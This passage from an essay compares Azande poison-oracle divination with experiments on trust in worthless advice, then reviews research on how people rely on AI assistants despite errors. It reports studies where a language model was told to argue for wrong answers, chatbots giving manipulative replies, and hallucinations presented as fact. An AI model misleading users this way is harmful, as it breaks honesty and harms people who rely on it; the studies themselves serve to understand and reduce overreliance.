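The anthropologist Pascal Boyer has another explanation for why people trust divination. According to Hong's summary in *Divination* (2025), many methods have "ostensive detachment", meaning that the verdict does not appear to depend on what the diviner wants. A neighbour who names a witch may have a grudge, which the chicken used in the poison oracle does not. Zeitlyn described the same argument to Feuchtwang. If a diviner follows the procedure correctly, people take him to be reporting an answer, not giving an opinion.

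Several details from the fieldwork fit this well. Nuosu diviners stay away from the debris that the family sorts. The Mambila have another divination method that the operator can manipulate directly, and they can blame him when its answers are wrong. When spider divination, which is harder for him to control, gives wrong answers, they subject the spider to an ordeal or abandon the pot. Benge was also hard for an operator to control.

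But detachment is not essential. Nuosu egg diviners often admit that they read the bubbles by intuition, and people still consult them. The Azande replaced benge with dabaya, which gives the operator more influence. Detachment also explains only why people might believe an answer is honest. A coin toss is impartial too, but people who accept its answer must also believe that it can somehow reveal the truth.

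Hong's account in *Divination* includes Boyer's idea but gives more weight to how people learn about a method's record. He argues that divination is basically what it appears to be, a way to get information, usually before making a decision. It lasts because the procedures seem plausible and because people hear more about the successes than the failures. He compares it to bloodletting, which doctors used for centuries although it generally did patients little good and often harmed them.

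The philosopher Maarten Boudry adds that fragile beliefs die out while those that can survive failure spread. A ritual with many steps has an advantage because people can always blame a failure on a step done wrongly. This could explain why the rules around benge were so elaborate, even if nobody designed them to protect the oracle. The change to dabaya is awkward for this account because dabaya came with fewer ready-made excuses. But the Azande adopted it after war had cut off the supply of benge, so its success does not show that people preferred a method with fewer excuses.

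The anthropologist Martin Holbraad argues that it is plainly wrong to think diviners are trying to provide accurate information. In a passage that Hong quotes, he writes that if divination is a technique for finding things out, "it is an astonishingly bad one". He wants a more charitable interpretation that does not make diviners look as if they are doing bad science.

Holbraad's conclusion does not follow from divination's poor record. Bloodletting was a bad way to treat most illnesses, but doctors who used it were still trying to cure people. The simulations and the example of the ten answers show how a person could honestly mistake a poor method for a good one. Holbraad's reading also makes it hard to explain why clients go to so much trouble over accuracy. Hong and Henrich list many cases of people repeating a procedure to be sure of the result. Greek generals repeated divinations before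 major decisions, and the Tiv of Nigeria wanted at least four signs to agree. When the Santal of South Asia got conflicting verdicts about where a witch was, they suspected that the witch was hiding. Mounce had already concluded from the Azande's second test and their excuses that they cared whether the oracle was accurate.

Holbraad could reply that people want an answer they can act on, and that repeating a procedure makes the answer feel more settled. This would fit the Nuosu habit of repeating a divination until they get a good sign, but it doesn't explain why they pay more for diviners with a record of accurate predictions, or why they demand bad news. Many of Hong and Henrich's Nuosu friends were afraid to consult a diviner in case he told them something terrible, which would make little sense unless they thought he might be right.

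Some rituals do suit a reading closer to Holbraad's. Nuosu families regularly hold a ceremony called xiaobu to protect the household from spirits and spells. It produces no answer to check, and some Nuosu say openly that it brings the family together. Yet if a serious misfortune soon follows, people may still blame the specialist who performed it.

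## Controlled experiments: how people judge advice and remedies that do not work

A fieldworker can see that people trust a method that does not work, but cannot change one circumstance at a time to find out why. In an experiment, researchers can make sure that a piece of advice or a remedy is worthless, vary how often it seems to succeed, and see how people judge it.

### Ten students and a random counsellor

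The closest laboratory parallel to benge is Harold Garfinkel's experiment with a fake counsellor, first published in 1962. Garfinkel invited students to a university psychiatry department to try what he described as a new form of psychotherapy, according to ReviseSociology's *Ethnomethodology* (2024). Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* gives the number of students as ten. Each student summarised a personal problem, then used an intercom to ask yes-or-no questions of a counsellor they could not see. The "counsellor" was an experimenter reading from a list of answers, half yes and half no, which Garfinkel had ordered using a table of random numbers. Every student received the same sequence. Garfinkel also recorded the students' thoughts about each answer.

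One student was Jewish and had been dating a woman who was not, which displeased his family. In the excerpt Zeitlyn reproduces, he asked whether he should keep seeing her, and the answer was no. He found this interesting. He had thought there was no great animosity between him and his father, but he wondered whether his father's dislike might grow, or whether an outsider could see things he could not. He then asked whether he should discuss the matter further with his father, and the answer was yes.

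Together the answers sound like advice from a cautious older friend, but the student supplied all the reasoning. Any other pair would have made sense too. If he had heard yes and then no, for example, he could have concluded that he should keep seeing her and stop arguing about it at home.

Garfinkel thought the students were doing what people do in every conversation. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he describes how people treat a remark as "the document of" an underlying pattern they already assume, then use that pattern to interpret the next remark. For example, a husband tells his wife that their four-year-old put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. She understands that the boy used to be too short to reach, and that he and his father must have stopped somewhere on the way home. She can work this out because her husband meant something by his remark, whereas the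 students used the same skill on answers that nobody had meant.

They sometimes had difficulty. A physics student asked whether he should change subjects, and the answer was no. Eight questions later he asked whether he would get a degree, and the answer was again no. He wondered aloud what he should do, then asked, "Are you still there?" The experimenter departed from his list of answers and said that he was. Zeitlyn invites the reader to imagine how the student would have reacted if the experimenter had kept to the list and said, "My answer is no."

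The two answers the physics student received conflict only if a man who is going to fail in physics ought to study something else. Other students also received answers that seemed inconsistent. They supposed that the adviser had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind or did not know enough about the problem, or that they had worded the question badly. They were also willing to wait for later answers to make sense of earlier ones. Some considered whether the answers were random but did not test this. If the next few answers made sense, their suspicion faded. Those who remained suspicious did not want to continue.

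A student could easily have tested the counsellor by asking the same question twice to see whether the answers agreed. The Azande did this with their second test, so they checked benge more strictly than the students checked the counsellor.

Garfinkel had no control group that received considered answers from a real counsellor, so we cannot tell whether the students trusted random advice any less than they would have trusted good advice. The students generally found the advice helpful, according to Quality Research International, but they might have said so out of politeness, or because it helps to talk a problem through. They also had good reason to expect a competent adviser in a psychiatry department. The experiment shows that people can hold a sensible conversation with a random source, but not how much the randomness mattered to them, or whether anyone broke off a relationship or stayed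 in physics because of the advice.

### How a useless pill earns a good name

Experiments on "illusions of causality" have the comparisons that Garfinkel's lacked. In these illusions, people think one event causes another when the two are unrelated. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) review about twenty years of their own work in *Illusions of causality*. In a typical experiment, the participant plays a doctor and sees the records of 40 or 50 invented patients, one at a time. Only some take a drug, and only some recover. The participant then rates the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

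They give this example of a pill that does nothing:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 80 | 20 |
| Did not take the pill | 80 | 20 |

The usual measure of whether the pill makes a difference is Δp, the recovery rate with the pill minus the recovery rate without it:

Δp = 80/100 − 80/100 = 0

The correct rating is therefore zero, but participants often give a higher one. They overrate a useless drug more when most patients recover anyway or when most patients take it, and especially when both are true.

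When many patients take the pill and many recover, there are more coincidences, cases in which someone takes the pill and gets better. Suppose the pill has no effect and 80% of 100 patients recover anyway. If 80 patients take it, 64 of them will recover, but if only 20 take it, 16 will. If 20 take it and the recovery rate is also 20%, only four will. People give extra weight to these coincidences, and when nearly everyone takes the pill, they see few patients who recover without it.

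People make this mistake even when they only watch. In one experiment, Matute and colleagues paired each person who chose when to give the drug with another who watched the same cases, and the two groups overrated the drug to a similar degree. The mistake can also arise without any wish to believe. The researchers simulated the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard model of learning that corrects its prediction after each case by a fraction of the error. Its estimate of a useless cause's effect was also too high at first, most of all when cause and outcome were both common, and then slowly approached the right value.

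Zande journeys probably met both conditions. Most would have ended safely anyway, and men who travelled only after a favourable verdict had hardly any journeys made without one for comparison.

The Azande trusted the expensive poison oracle more than the free termite oracle, which is the opposite of what an experiment by Matute and colleagues would suggest. Participants who were told that a useless drug always had side effects gave it to fewer patients, and were less likely to think it worked, than participants whose drug had none. If an oracle's price works like a drug's side effects, people should find it easier to see through an expensive oracle than a free one. The princes' backing may have outweighed this effect. Expense may also do little good when people respond to it by saving the oracle for their most serious questions, because they then have no similar decisions made without the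 oracle to compare with.

### Teaching people to leave the pill out

The illusion weakens when people see more cases without the supposed cause. Participants who are trying to cure as many patients as possible tend to give the drug to most of them. If the experimenter instead asks participants to find out whether the drug works, and suggests giving it to about half the patients, they judge it much more accurately.

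In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this habit to 1,668 pupils, about 14 years old on average, at 40 Spanish schools. The instructors first handed out a metal ring and falsely said that its new material improved physical and mental abilities. The pupils solved a maze and played a memory game only while wearing the ring, so they could not compare their performance with and without it. Volunteers then did stability and flexibility exercises, first without the ring and then with it, so they had already warmed up when they put it on. Afterwards, 90% of the pupils thought the ring worked at least a little.

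The instructors then revealed the trick and explained what was wrong with the tests. One of their examples was a cold remedy, which seems to work because colds go away anyway. Another was a fertiliser trial that compared treated plants in rainy Bilbao with untreated ones in the Sahara.

Next, the pupils judged two imaginary drugs. With the useless one, 75% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. With the effective one, 75% recovered if they took it and 12.5% if they did not. Pupils who had done the training rated the useless drug lower than pupils who had attended an astronomy workshop instead, by 0.48 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They also gave it to 53% of patients, compared with 66% in the other group. The two groups' ratings of the effective drug did not differ significantly, so the training had not simply made the pupils doubt everything.

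Six months later, 353 pupils took a new test about injections that were supposed to make aliens harmless. The trained pupils still did better than classmates of the same age who had missed the training, and Martínez and colleagues calculate that 51% of the original effect remained. The result is encouraging because the new story had nothing to do with rings or medicine.

Pandemic rules forced the researchers to assign whole classes to the training, but their analysis treated the pupils as separate individuals, which can make a result look more certain than it is. But a smaller pilot study that assigned pupils individually found nearly the same effect. A bigger limitation is that the task gave pupils the four kinds of case one after another and let them withhold the drug whenever they liked. The researchers did not test whether a pupil would withhold a remedy from a sick relative.

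### Why some rituals sound more convincing

People must find a method plausible enough to try before they can misjudge its results. The psychologists Cristine Legare and André Souza studied this in Brazil, where people use rituals called simpatias for problems ranging from asthma to infidelity. A simpatia gives instructions without explaining how the steps could produce the result.

In experiments published in 2012, Legare and Souza wrote new simpatias modelled on real ones and varied one feature at a time. Across three studies, they asked 162 people in Brazil how well each would work. People expected a ritual to work better if it had more steps, involved repeating a procedure, or included a religious icon. The researchers then asked 68 people in the United States, who had not grown up with simpatias, to judge the same rituals, and found similar preferences.

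More steps and more repetition often help with ordinary tasks. Scrubbing a pot three times, for example, gets it cleaner than scrubbing once. Legare and Souza propose that people apply the same intuitions to rituals. Hong describes a similar account of bloodletting, in which the practice draws on the intuition that letting something bad out of the body should make a person better.

A consultation of benge involved many steps and much repetition, which could supply excuses for failure, as in Boudry's account. The Brazilian results suggest that a complicated ritual may also seem more powerful before it has failed at all. However, Legare and Souza's participants judged written descriptions of unfamiliar rituals and never saw whether the rituals worked. Azande boys, by contrast, saw their elders rely on benge long before they could judge whether the procedure sounded convincing.

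In a second pair of experiments, published in 2014, Legare and Souza had people unscramble sentences before rating rituals. Those whose sentences contained words about randomness rated the rituals as more effective than those whose sentences were neutral or merely unpleasant. This would fit Markó's argument that people in turmoil have more need of oracles, but the Brazilian experiment had only 40 participants and the American one 94. Many other findings based on unscrambling sentences have failed to replicate, so this one needs to be repeated with a large sample before anyone relies on it.

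### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In an experiment published in 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard tested what happens when people learn that the evidence for a belief was worthless. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Some students heard that they had got 24 out of 25 right, others 17 and others only 10.

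The experimenter then admitted that he had decided the scores in advance. When the students estimated how well they had really done, those given high scores still rated themselves better at the task than those given low scores did. This is probably because they had already found reasons for their scores. A student given a high score might have attributed it to her sensitivity to other people's moods, and that reason would still have seemed sound after she learned that the score was made up.

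The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained how first impressions can survive in this way. Cathy McFarland, Adeline Cheam and Roger Buehler published a replication in 2007, in which beliefs again persisted when they told people only that their scores were false. The beliefs mostly went away when they added that the test itself was bogus and so could not have measured anyone's ability.

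This resembles the difference between bad powder and a worthless oracle. Much like the students who learned that their scores were false, a Zande who threw away a packet of benge had learned that its answers were false, but not that no powder could detect a witch. The comparison has limits, because the students were judging their own abilities and might have had other reasons to think well or badly of them.

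More recent research has used false news instead of test scores. In 2023, Jana Siebert and Johannes Siebert reported an experiment with 251 people in which a false story still affected opinions after people learned it was untrue. A message arguing the opposite case did the most to reverse this effect. Unlike a retraction, which left people's reasons for the old view in place, the message gave them reasons for a different one. Polanyi and Horton had similarly argued that people seldom give up a system of ideas until they have another to replace it.

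### The flood that did not come

Many psychology books make a stronger claim, that failure makes believers more committed. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The researchers and several paid observers joined the group under false pretences.

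No saucer or flood arrived. Early that morning, Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger attributed this to "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy could not easily admit that it was wrong, and each new convert would help reassure them.

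The story came from observers who had joined the group, and there was no comparison group, so it was not a controlled experiment. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues that it was also largely untrue. He compared the book with the researchers' own notes, which had recently become available in Festinger's papers, and with UFO magazines of the time.

The notes show that the group was looking for converts well before the flood was due. Martin's follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, had published the prophecy in a magazine and tried to interest a book publisher. Martin had clashed with local police over her work with high-school students. On 18 December, Riecken himself wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". The book's main evidence of a change was that the group refused most interviews before the date and sought out reporters afterwards.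 Kelly suggests that the members had been busy preparing to leave the planet, and afterwards wanted to give their side to newspapers that were mocking them.

The researchers also helped to cause what they reported. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and left the house. Laughead followed, and when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead gave a long speech about keeping faith. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened and started writing, and the message about the cancelled flood followed. Another observer had won the group's trust by inventing a dream about being rescued from a flood.

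Riecken's behaviour makes the episode useless as evidence of what the group would have done by itself. Martin might have persisted even without him, since she had offered one explanation before he intervened.

Later events are harder to interpret. The group soon broke up. By 1955 Martin was telling a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly counts Martin's remark as recanting, and points out that she never defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. But these remarks also look like secondary elaborations, because Martin and Laughead gave up the literal prediction while leaving open the possibility that the messages were genuine. Martin and the Laugheads went on studying messages from space for years.

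The historian Aaron Gulyas made a similar point in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened, and that the study's flaws did less damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly believed. Kelly answers that Festinger and his colleagues had set a narrower test. They expected disappointed Christians to abandon the sect whose prophecy had failed, but not Christianity itself, so a general belief in UFOs should not count as survival here.

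Kelly is right about the book's claim, and Gulyas is right about the point that matters for studying oracles. A Zande who rejected one verdict and consulted benge again the next week acted much as Martin did. The evidence indicates that several believers kept their faith for a few days and that the leaders went on trusting the same kind of source for much longer, but it does not support the claim that the failure strengthened belief in the prophecy or led to a new enthusiasm for recruiting.

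Evidence from other groups does not support the stronger claim. Kelly cites research on a Bahá'í group that lost members and enthusiasm after its prediction failed, and on Jehovah's Witnesses, whose recruiting suffered after their predicted dates failed. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), he argues that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive failed prophecies because groups that collapse are harder to find and study. In the published cases, the most common result was the end of the group. Groups that based a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on a leader's personal revelations.

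That difference may help to explain why belief in benge survived its failures. Martin staked her authority on one date, and most of her neighbours thought she was ridiculous. The poison oracle answered thousands of small questions for people who all accepted it, and no single answer put the institution at risk.

### What the volunteers did not have to live with

Participants in these experiments overrated worthless pills without elders to persuade them, a court to enforce the results or years of stories about successful cures, so the error does not require these influences. The experiments cannot show how much such influences would add to the error, because the volunteers had usually first encountered the pill or the counsellor that day. A Zande man had heard about benge since childhood, mostly from people he depended on.

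Ross and his colleagues could also speak about the students' scores with an authority that nobody had about benge. They had invented the scores themselves, so the students had good reason to believe them when they said so. A British judge who dismissed the oracle had no such special knowledge of it.

Higher stakes could improve or worsen people's judgment. A father with a sick child may examine a remedy more carefully than a student examines an imaginary drug. But he is also less willing to withhold it, and without untreated cases he has nothing to compare it with.

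The Spanish pupils could leave patients untreated without consequences because the patients were fictitious. To make the same comparison, a Zande would have had to set out on half his journeys without the oracle's verdict, and he would have struggled to find anyone to go with him.

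## Experiments and deployed systems: whether trust in AI survives its errors

Benge verdicts gave the Azande no information about witches and so deserved no trust. Advice from artificial intelligence (AI) is often right, and people who ignore all of it lose many good answers. But it also contains errors, which people would accept if they trusted it completely. The aim is therefore to trust AI as much as its accuracy warrants.

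Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. It put 4,326 factual questions with known answers to Google and checked the summaries that appeared with the search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the summaries were correct in October and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. But only 39% of the later summaries were both correct and fully supported by the pages they linked to. Google said the study had "serious holes" and that the questions were unlike real searches. Oumi also used AI models to mark the answers, and people checked only a small sample of the marking.

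The 91% figure applies to short factual questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. DW, one of the broadcasters, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and a fifth contained major factual errors. The same level of trust is therefore not appropriate for every question.

Trusting AI less can also make people's answers worse. Suppose an assistant is right 91% of the time and its user would get half the questions right alone. If she accepts every answer, she will also be right 91% of the time. If a warning leads her to reject a fifth of the answers at random and use her own judgement, she will be right about 83% of the time. If she can instead spot and correct half of the assistant's errors, she will be right more than 95% of the time. (Apart from the 91%, these figures are invented.) Researchers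 call accepting wrong advice "overreliance", and following good advice while rejecting bad advice "appropriate reliance". A remedy can reduce overreliance without making reliance more appropriate.

### Help from an AI that was not there

People sometimes credit an AI with help when there is no AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which some participants believed an AI was adapting word puzzles to suit them. Everyone got puzzles of the same difficulty and no help. Those who believed in the AI expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought it had helped them.

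Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether a negative description of the AI would remove this effect. They attached electrodes to 64 people and asked them to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers said that an AI would adjust the pace of the task to each person's stress in one half of the session and would be off in the other half, but the pace was random throughout. They told some participants that the AI was reliable and improved performance. They told the others that it was untested and risky, and that it worsened performance and raised stress.

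Both groups expected to do better with the AI on, and they still held this opinion after the task. They also did somewhat better when they thought it was on, apparently because they took in information faster. An online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations.

The participants were partly right, since believing in the AI may have helped them even though it did not exist. A Zande hunter with a favourable verdict might similarly have hunted with more confidence. But the participants had little chance to discover that there was no AI, because they were told whether their answers were correct only during 50 practice trials, not during the main trials.

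In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in questionnaires and play an investment game. Each person then read three made-up predictions about their own investing, falsely attributed to an AI, astrology and personality psychology.

People who received favourable predictions rated the AI's prediction at about 5.1 out of 7 for validity, the psychological one about the same, and the astrological one about 0.7 points lower. People rated unfavourable predictions 1.2 points lower than favourable ones, whatever the source. Azande men were also slow to accept a verdict that harmed their interests.

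People who believed the astrological prediction more also tended to believe the AI's more. For each extra point that someone gave the astrological prediction, they gave the AI's about 0.3 points more, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, personality and other differences. An analytical style of thinking made no clear difference. The link is weaker evidence of superstition than it looks, because each person rated all three predictions on the same scales, and people who give generous ratings in general would produce the same pattern.

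### What people do after seeing an error

Early research suggested that people were too quick to give up on machines. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion".

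More recent experiments have had different results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows what that chance would be worth if the tool kept failing at the same rate.

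| Failures seen | Average bid | Value of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The participants lowered their bids after seeing more errors, but by much less than the tool's value fell. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected more failures than they saw in the demonstration. Such failures would lower the true values and bring them closer together. Even so, the people who had seen an accurate tool seem to have trusted it too little, and those who had seen a bad one were not far wrong.

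People differ in how much they say errors affect their trust in AI. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed people about "hallucinations", which are false statements that a language model presents as facts. Of the respondents, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Some of those who reported a significant loss had probably not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example.

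Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closest to testing what happened with benge, because they gave some people an adviser that was always wrong. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. After each conversation, the researchers told some people the correct answer and told others nothing.

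The table shows the share of people who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, they had felt unsure about this question. In the third, they had answered it correctly and were 95% confident on average.

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
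| 2 (unsure) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (confident and right) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (confident and right) | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. (The ten-point gap in the last row could easily be chance.) People in these experiments had high trust in the assistant before it had proved itself, and mostly lost trust only when they learned that it had been wrong.

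Participants did notice some of the errors without help. On the first question of the second experiment, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 88% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. Afterwards, participants rated the assistant that was always wrong as less accurate than the one that was always right, but they had followed both equally often on the final question.

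In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another person instead of a language model, and all of them learned the correct answers. Across all five questions, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 65% of the time. Earlier errors reduced the model's influence much more than the human advisers'. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers. This partly agrees with Dietvorst's finding that people judge a machine's errors harshly, but participants still followed the unreliable model at least as often as an equally unreliable person.

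These conversations were unusual because the researchers had told the model to mislead people, and each participant had only four earlier answers to judge it by. An ordinary chatbot makes errors less often, so they could be harder to notice.

### Excuses for the machine

The Azande protected benge with secondary elaborations. People make excuses for chatbots too, and some of these are true.

For *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), researchers asked 162 people to imagine that a chatbot had made various mistakes, then sorted their comments. The table gives some of the results for two of the mistakes. A dash means the researchers did not report that reaction.

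| Reaction | Wrong booking time | Invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| The error is minor | 18% | – |
| The user was at fault | 12% | 4% |
| The AI lacked current information | 11% | – |
| AI can learn or improve | 10% | 14% |
| AI sometimes makes mistakes | – | 20% |
| Trust depends on how it does in future | 12% | 20% |
| No more trust | 9% | 18% |

People who know more about AI may be especially likely to blame the user. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), experienced users often said the person in a scenario had written a poor prompt (the instruction given to the chatbot). *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) found that some people blamed users for falling for a chatbot's manipulative replies.

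People who blame an AI's error on a bad prompt are sometimes right. *ChatBench* (2025) examined more than 300 conversations in which people used GPT-4o and ended up with a wrong answer, on questions the model had answered correctly 50 times out of 50 when given the full text. In 36% of these conversations, the model gave the right answer but the person did not use it. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one. Most of these users had not started with wording close to the original question, so the prompt was probably often to blame.

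Someone who blames a chatbot's error on an incomplete prompt can check by asking again with the full question. But if they blame the prompt after every failure and never try a better one, the excuse protects their trust in the chatbot, just as blaming a broken taboo protected Azande trust in benge, the oracle poison.

Blaming an old version is also reasonable up to a point. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that the rate of failed conversations dropped from 41.7% with older models to under 10% with newer ones. But most of the remaining failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no sign of noticing a problem. Google's summaries improved in one way but became harder to check. The Decoder reports that users could not verify 37% of the correct answers from the links under the older model, and 56% under the newer one. To find out whether an update has fixed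 a fault, a user has to repeat the questions that went wrong before.

Users' own counts of failures may mislead them, since someone who never checks a chatbot's replies may sincerely report that it has never failed. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which analysed a large collection of real conversations, found that skilled users, who attempted harder problems and checked the replies more carefully, had more failures than unskilled ones.

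Chatbots, unlike benge, can also produce excuses for their own errors. In one scene in *Who's Sorry Now*, a fictional user, Alice, finds that an article the chatbot recommended does not exist. In one of the apologies, the chatbot explains that it works from patterns in its training data and cannot verify its answers as it writes them. It then recommends another article, and Alice replies that it sounds right. She does not look it up, although the explanation applies equally to the second article. Across all the scenes, participants preferred apologies with an explanation to those without one.

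### Do the remedies work?

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, when people were told the correct answers, an assistant that had always been right was 46 percentage points more persuasive than one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, it had no advantage. Even with feedback, 61% of people in the first experiment who were unsure of an answer followed an assistant that they knew had been wrong four times in a row. Outside a laboratory, people may learn the correct answer years later or never, as when someone asks for career advice and cannot find out how the other career would have gone.

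Warnings are much easier to give, but they seem to do less. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, yet in the second experiment the assistant that was always wrong persuaded 89% of them on the last question. Since everyone got this warning, we cannot tell how they would have behaved without it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a better test, in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. Some saw a permanent warning, others saw highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and others got advice that only implied the answer. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but none generally improved appropriate reliance, so people rejected good advice along with the bad. In some groups, people felt more confident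 after wrongly following or rejecting the AI's advice.

A chatbot can also express doubt in ordinary words. *Is That Clear?* (2026), in a review of earlier research, notes that people may rely less on answers phrased as uncertain in the first person, such as "I'm not sure". Such wording helps users find errors only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, nine of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 20. If those 20 include seven of the wrong answers, a user who checks only them will catch most of the errors. If the doubts are random, she will catch about two.

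Explanations have a similar weakness because, according to the same review, they can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. However, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. People would not have that clue if a wrong answer came with a fluent and consistent explanation.

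All of Jones and colleagues' participants gave their own answers and rated their confidence before they spoke to the assistant, so they had an opinion to compare with its advice. Many still abandoned correct answers. Answering first may have protected them a little, but the experiments had no group that skipped this step.

Other designs make people think after they have seen the AI's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several of these on writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. People were best at judging whether there was an error when the design directed them to the assumptions behind the AI's plan. A design based on "what if" questions did worse than no intervention, and combining the two did worse than using the assumptions alone. *Is That Clear?* adds that people tend to dislike interventions that make them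 deliberate, even when these reduce overreliance, which gives companies that want satisfied customers a reason to leave them out.

Getting a second opinion is the remedy that most resembles the Azande's second test. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asked a language model the same question repeatedly and took its most common answer. The share of replies that gave that answer predicted whether it was right better than the model's stated confidence did.

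Agreement between two AI systems is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the systems tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 91 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 84 questions, and 99% of the shared answers will be right. But if six of each system's nine errors are the same (an invented figure), they will agree on 94 questions, and only 94% of the shared answers will be right. Two models trained on much of the same text may well share errors.

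### Horizon and the Post Office

The British Post Office's Horizon system was accounting software, not AI, but it shows what can happen when an institution defends a machine against the people who use it. The Post Office installed Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in its branches from 1999. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally demanded that they repay it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of those prosecutions.

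Many subpostmasters doubted the software from the start, because they knew they had not taken the money. But each could see only their own branch. Many later said the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that could have shown whether the software was at fault.

From 2000, courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters therefore had to find grounds for doubting Horizon, although its records belonged to the Post Office, which was prosecuting them. Lawyers for Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey accused of stealing £74,000, asked for more of Horizon's data. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. After the trial, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the verdict would discourage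 others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

The Post Office said that Horizon was robust and handled huge numbers of transactions correctly. This was largely true, but it did not show who was to blame for a particular shortfall. Suppose that in 10,000 monthly accounts, ten show a shortfall because of theft and ten because of a software fault. Horizon would be right about 99.9% of the accounts, but half of the people it seemed to incriminate would be innocent. (These figures are invented.)

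In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for the prosecution without mentioning faults in Horizon that he knew about. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness but did not tell the people it had already helped to convict. By then, misplaced trust alone can hardly explain why it kept defending Horizon. It also had money and a reputation to protect, and admitting the faults would have reopened hundreds of cases.

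Alan Bates and 554 other claimants pooled their evidence in a civil case. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. He compared the Post Office's position to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament cleared hundreds more by law in 2024.

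The Zande princes also controlled the final verdict, although nobody could have used their records to prove an oracle wrong. Horizon left data that experts could examine, but a court examined it only after about twenty years and a lawsuit by 555 people.

### Invented cases in court filings

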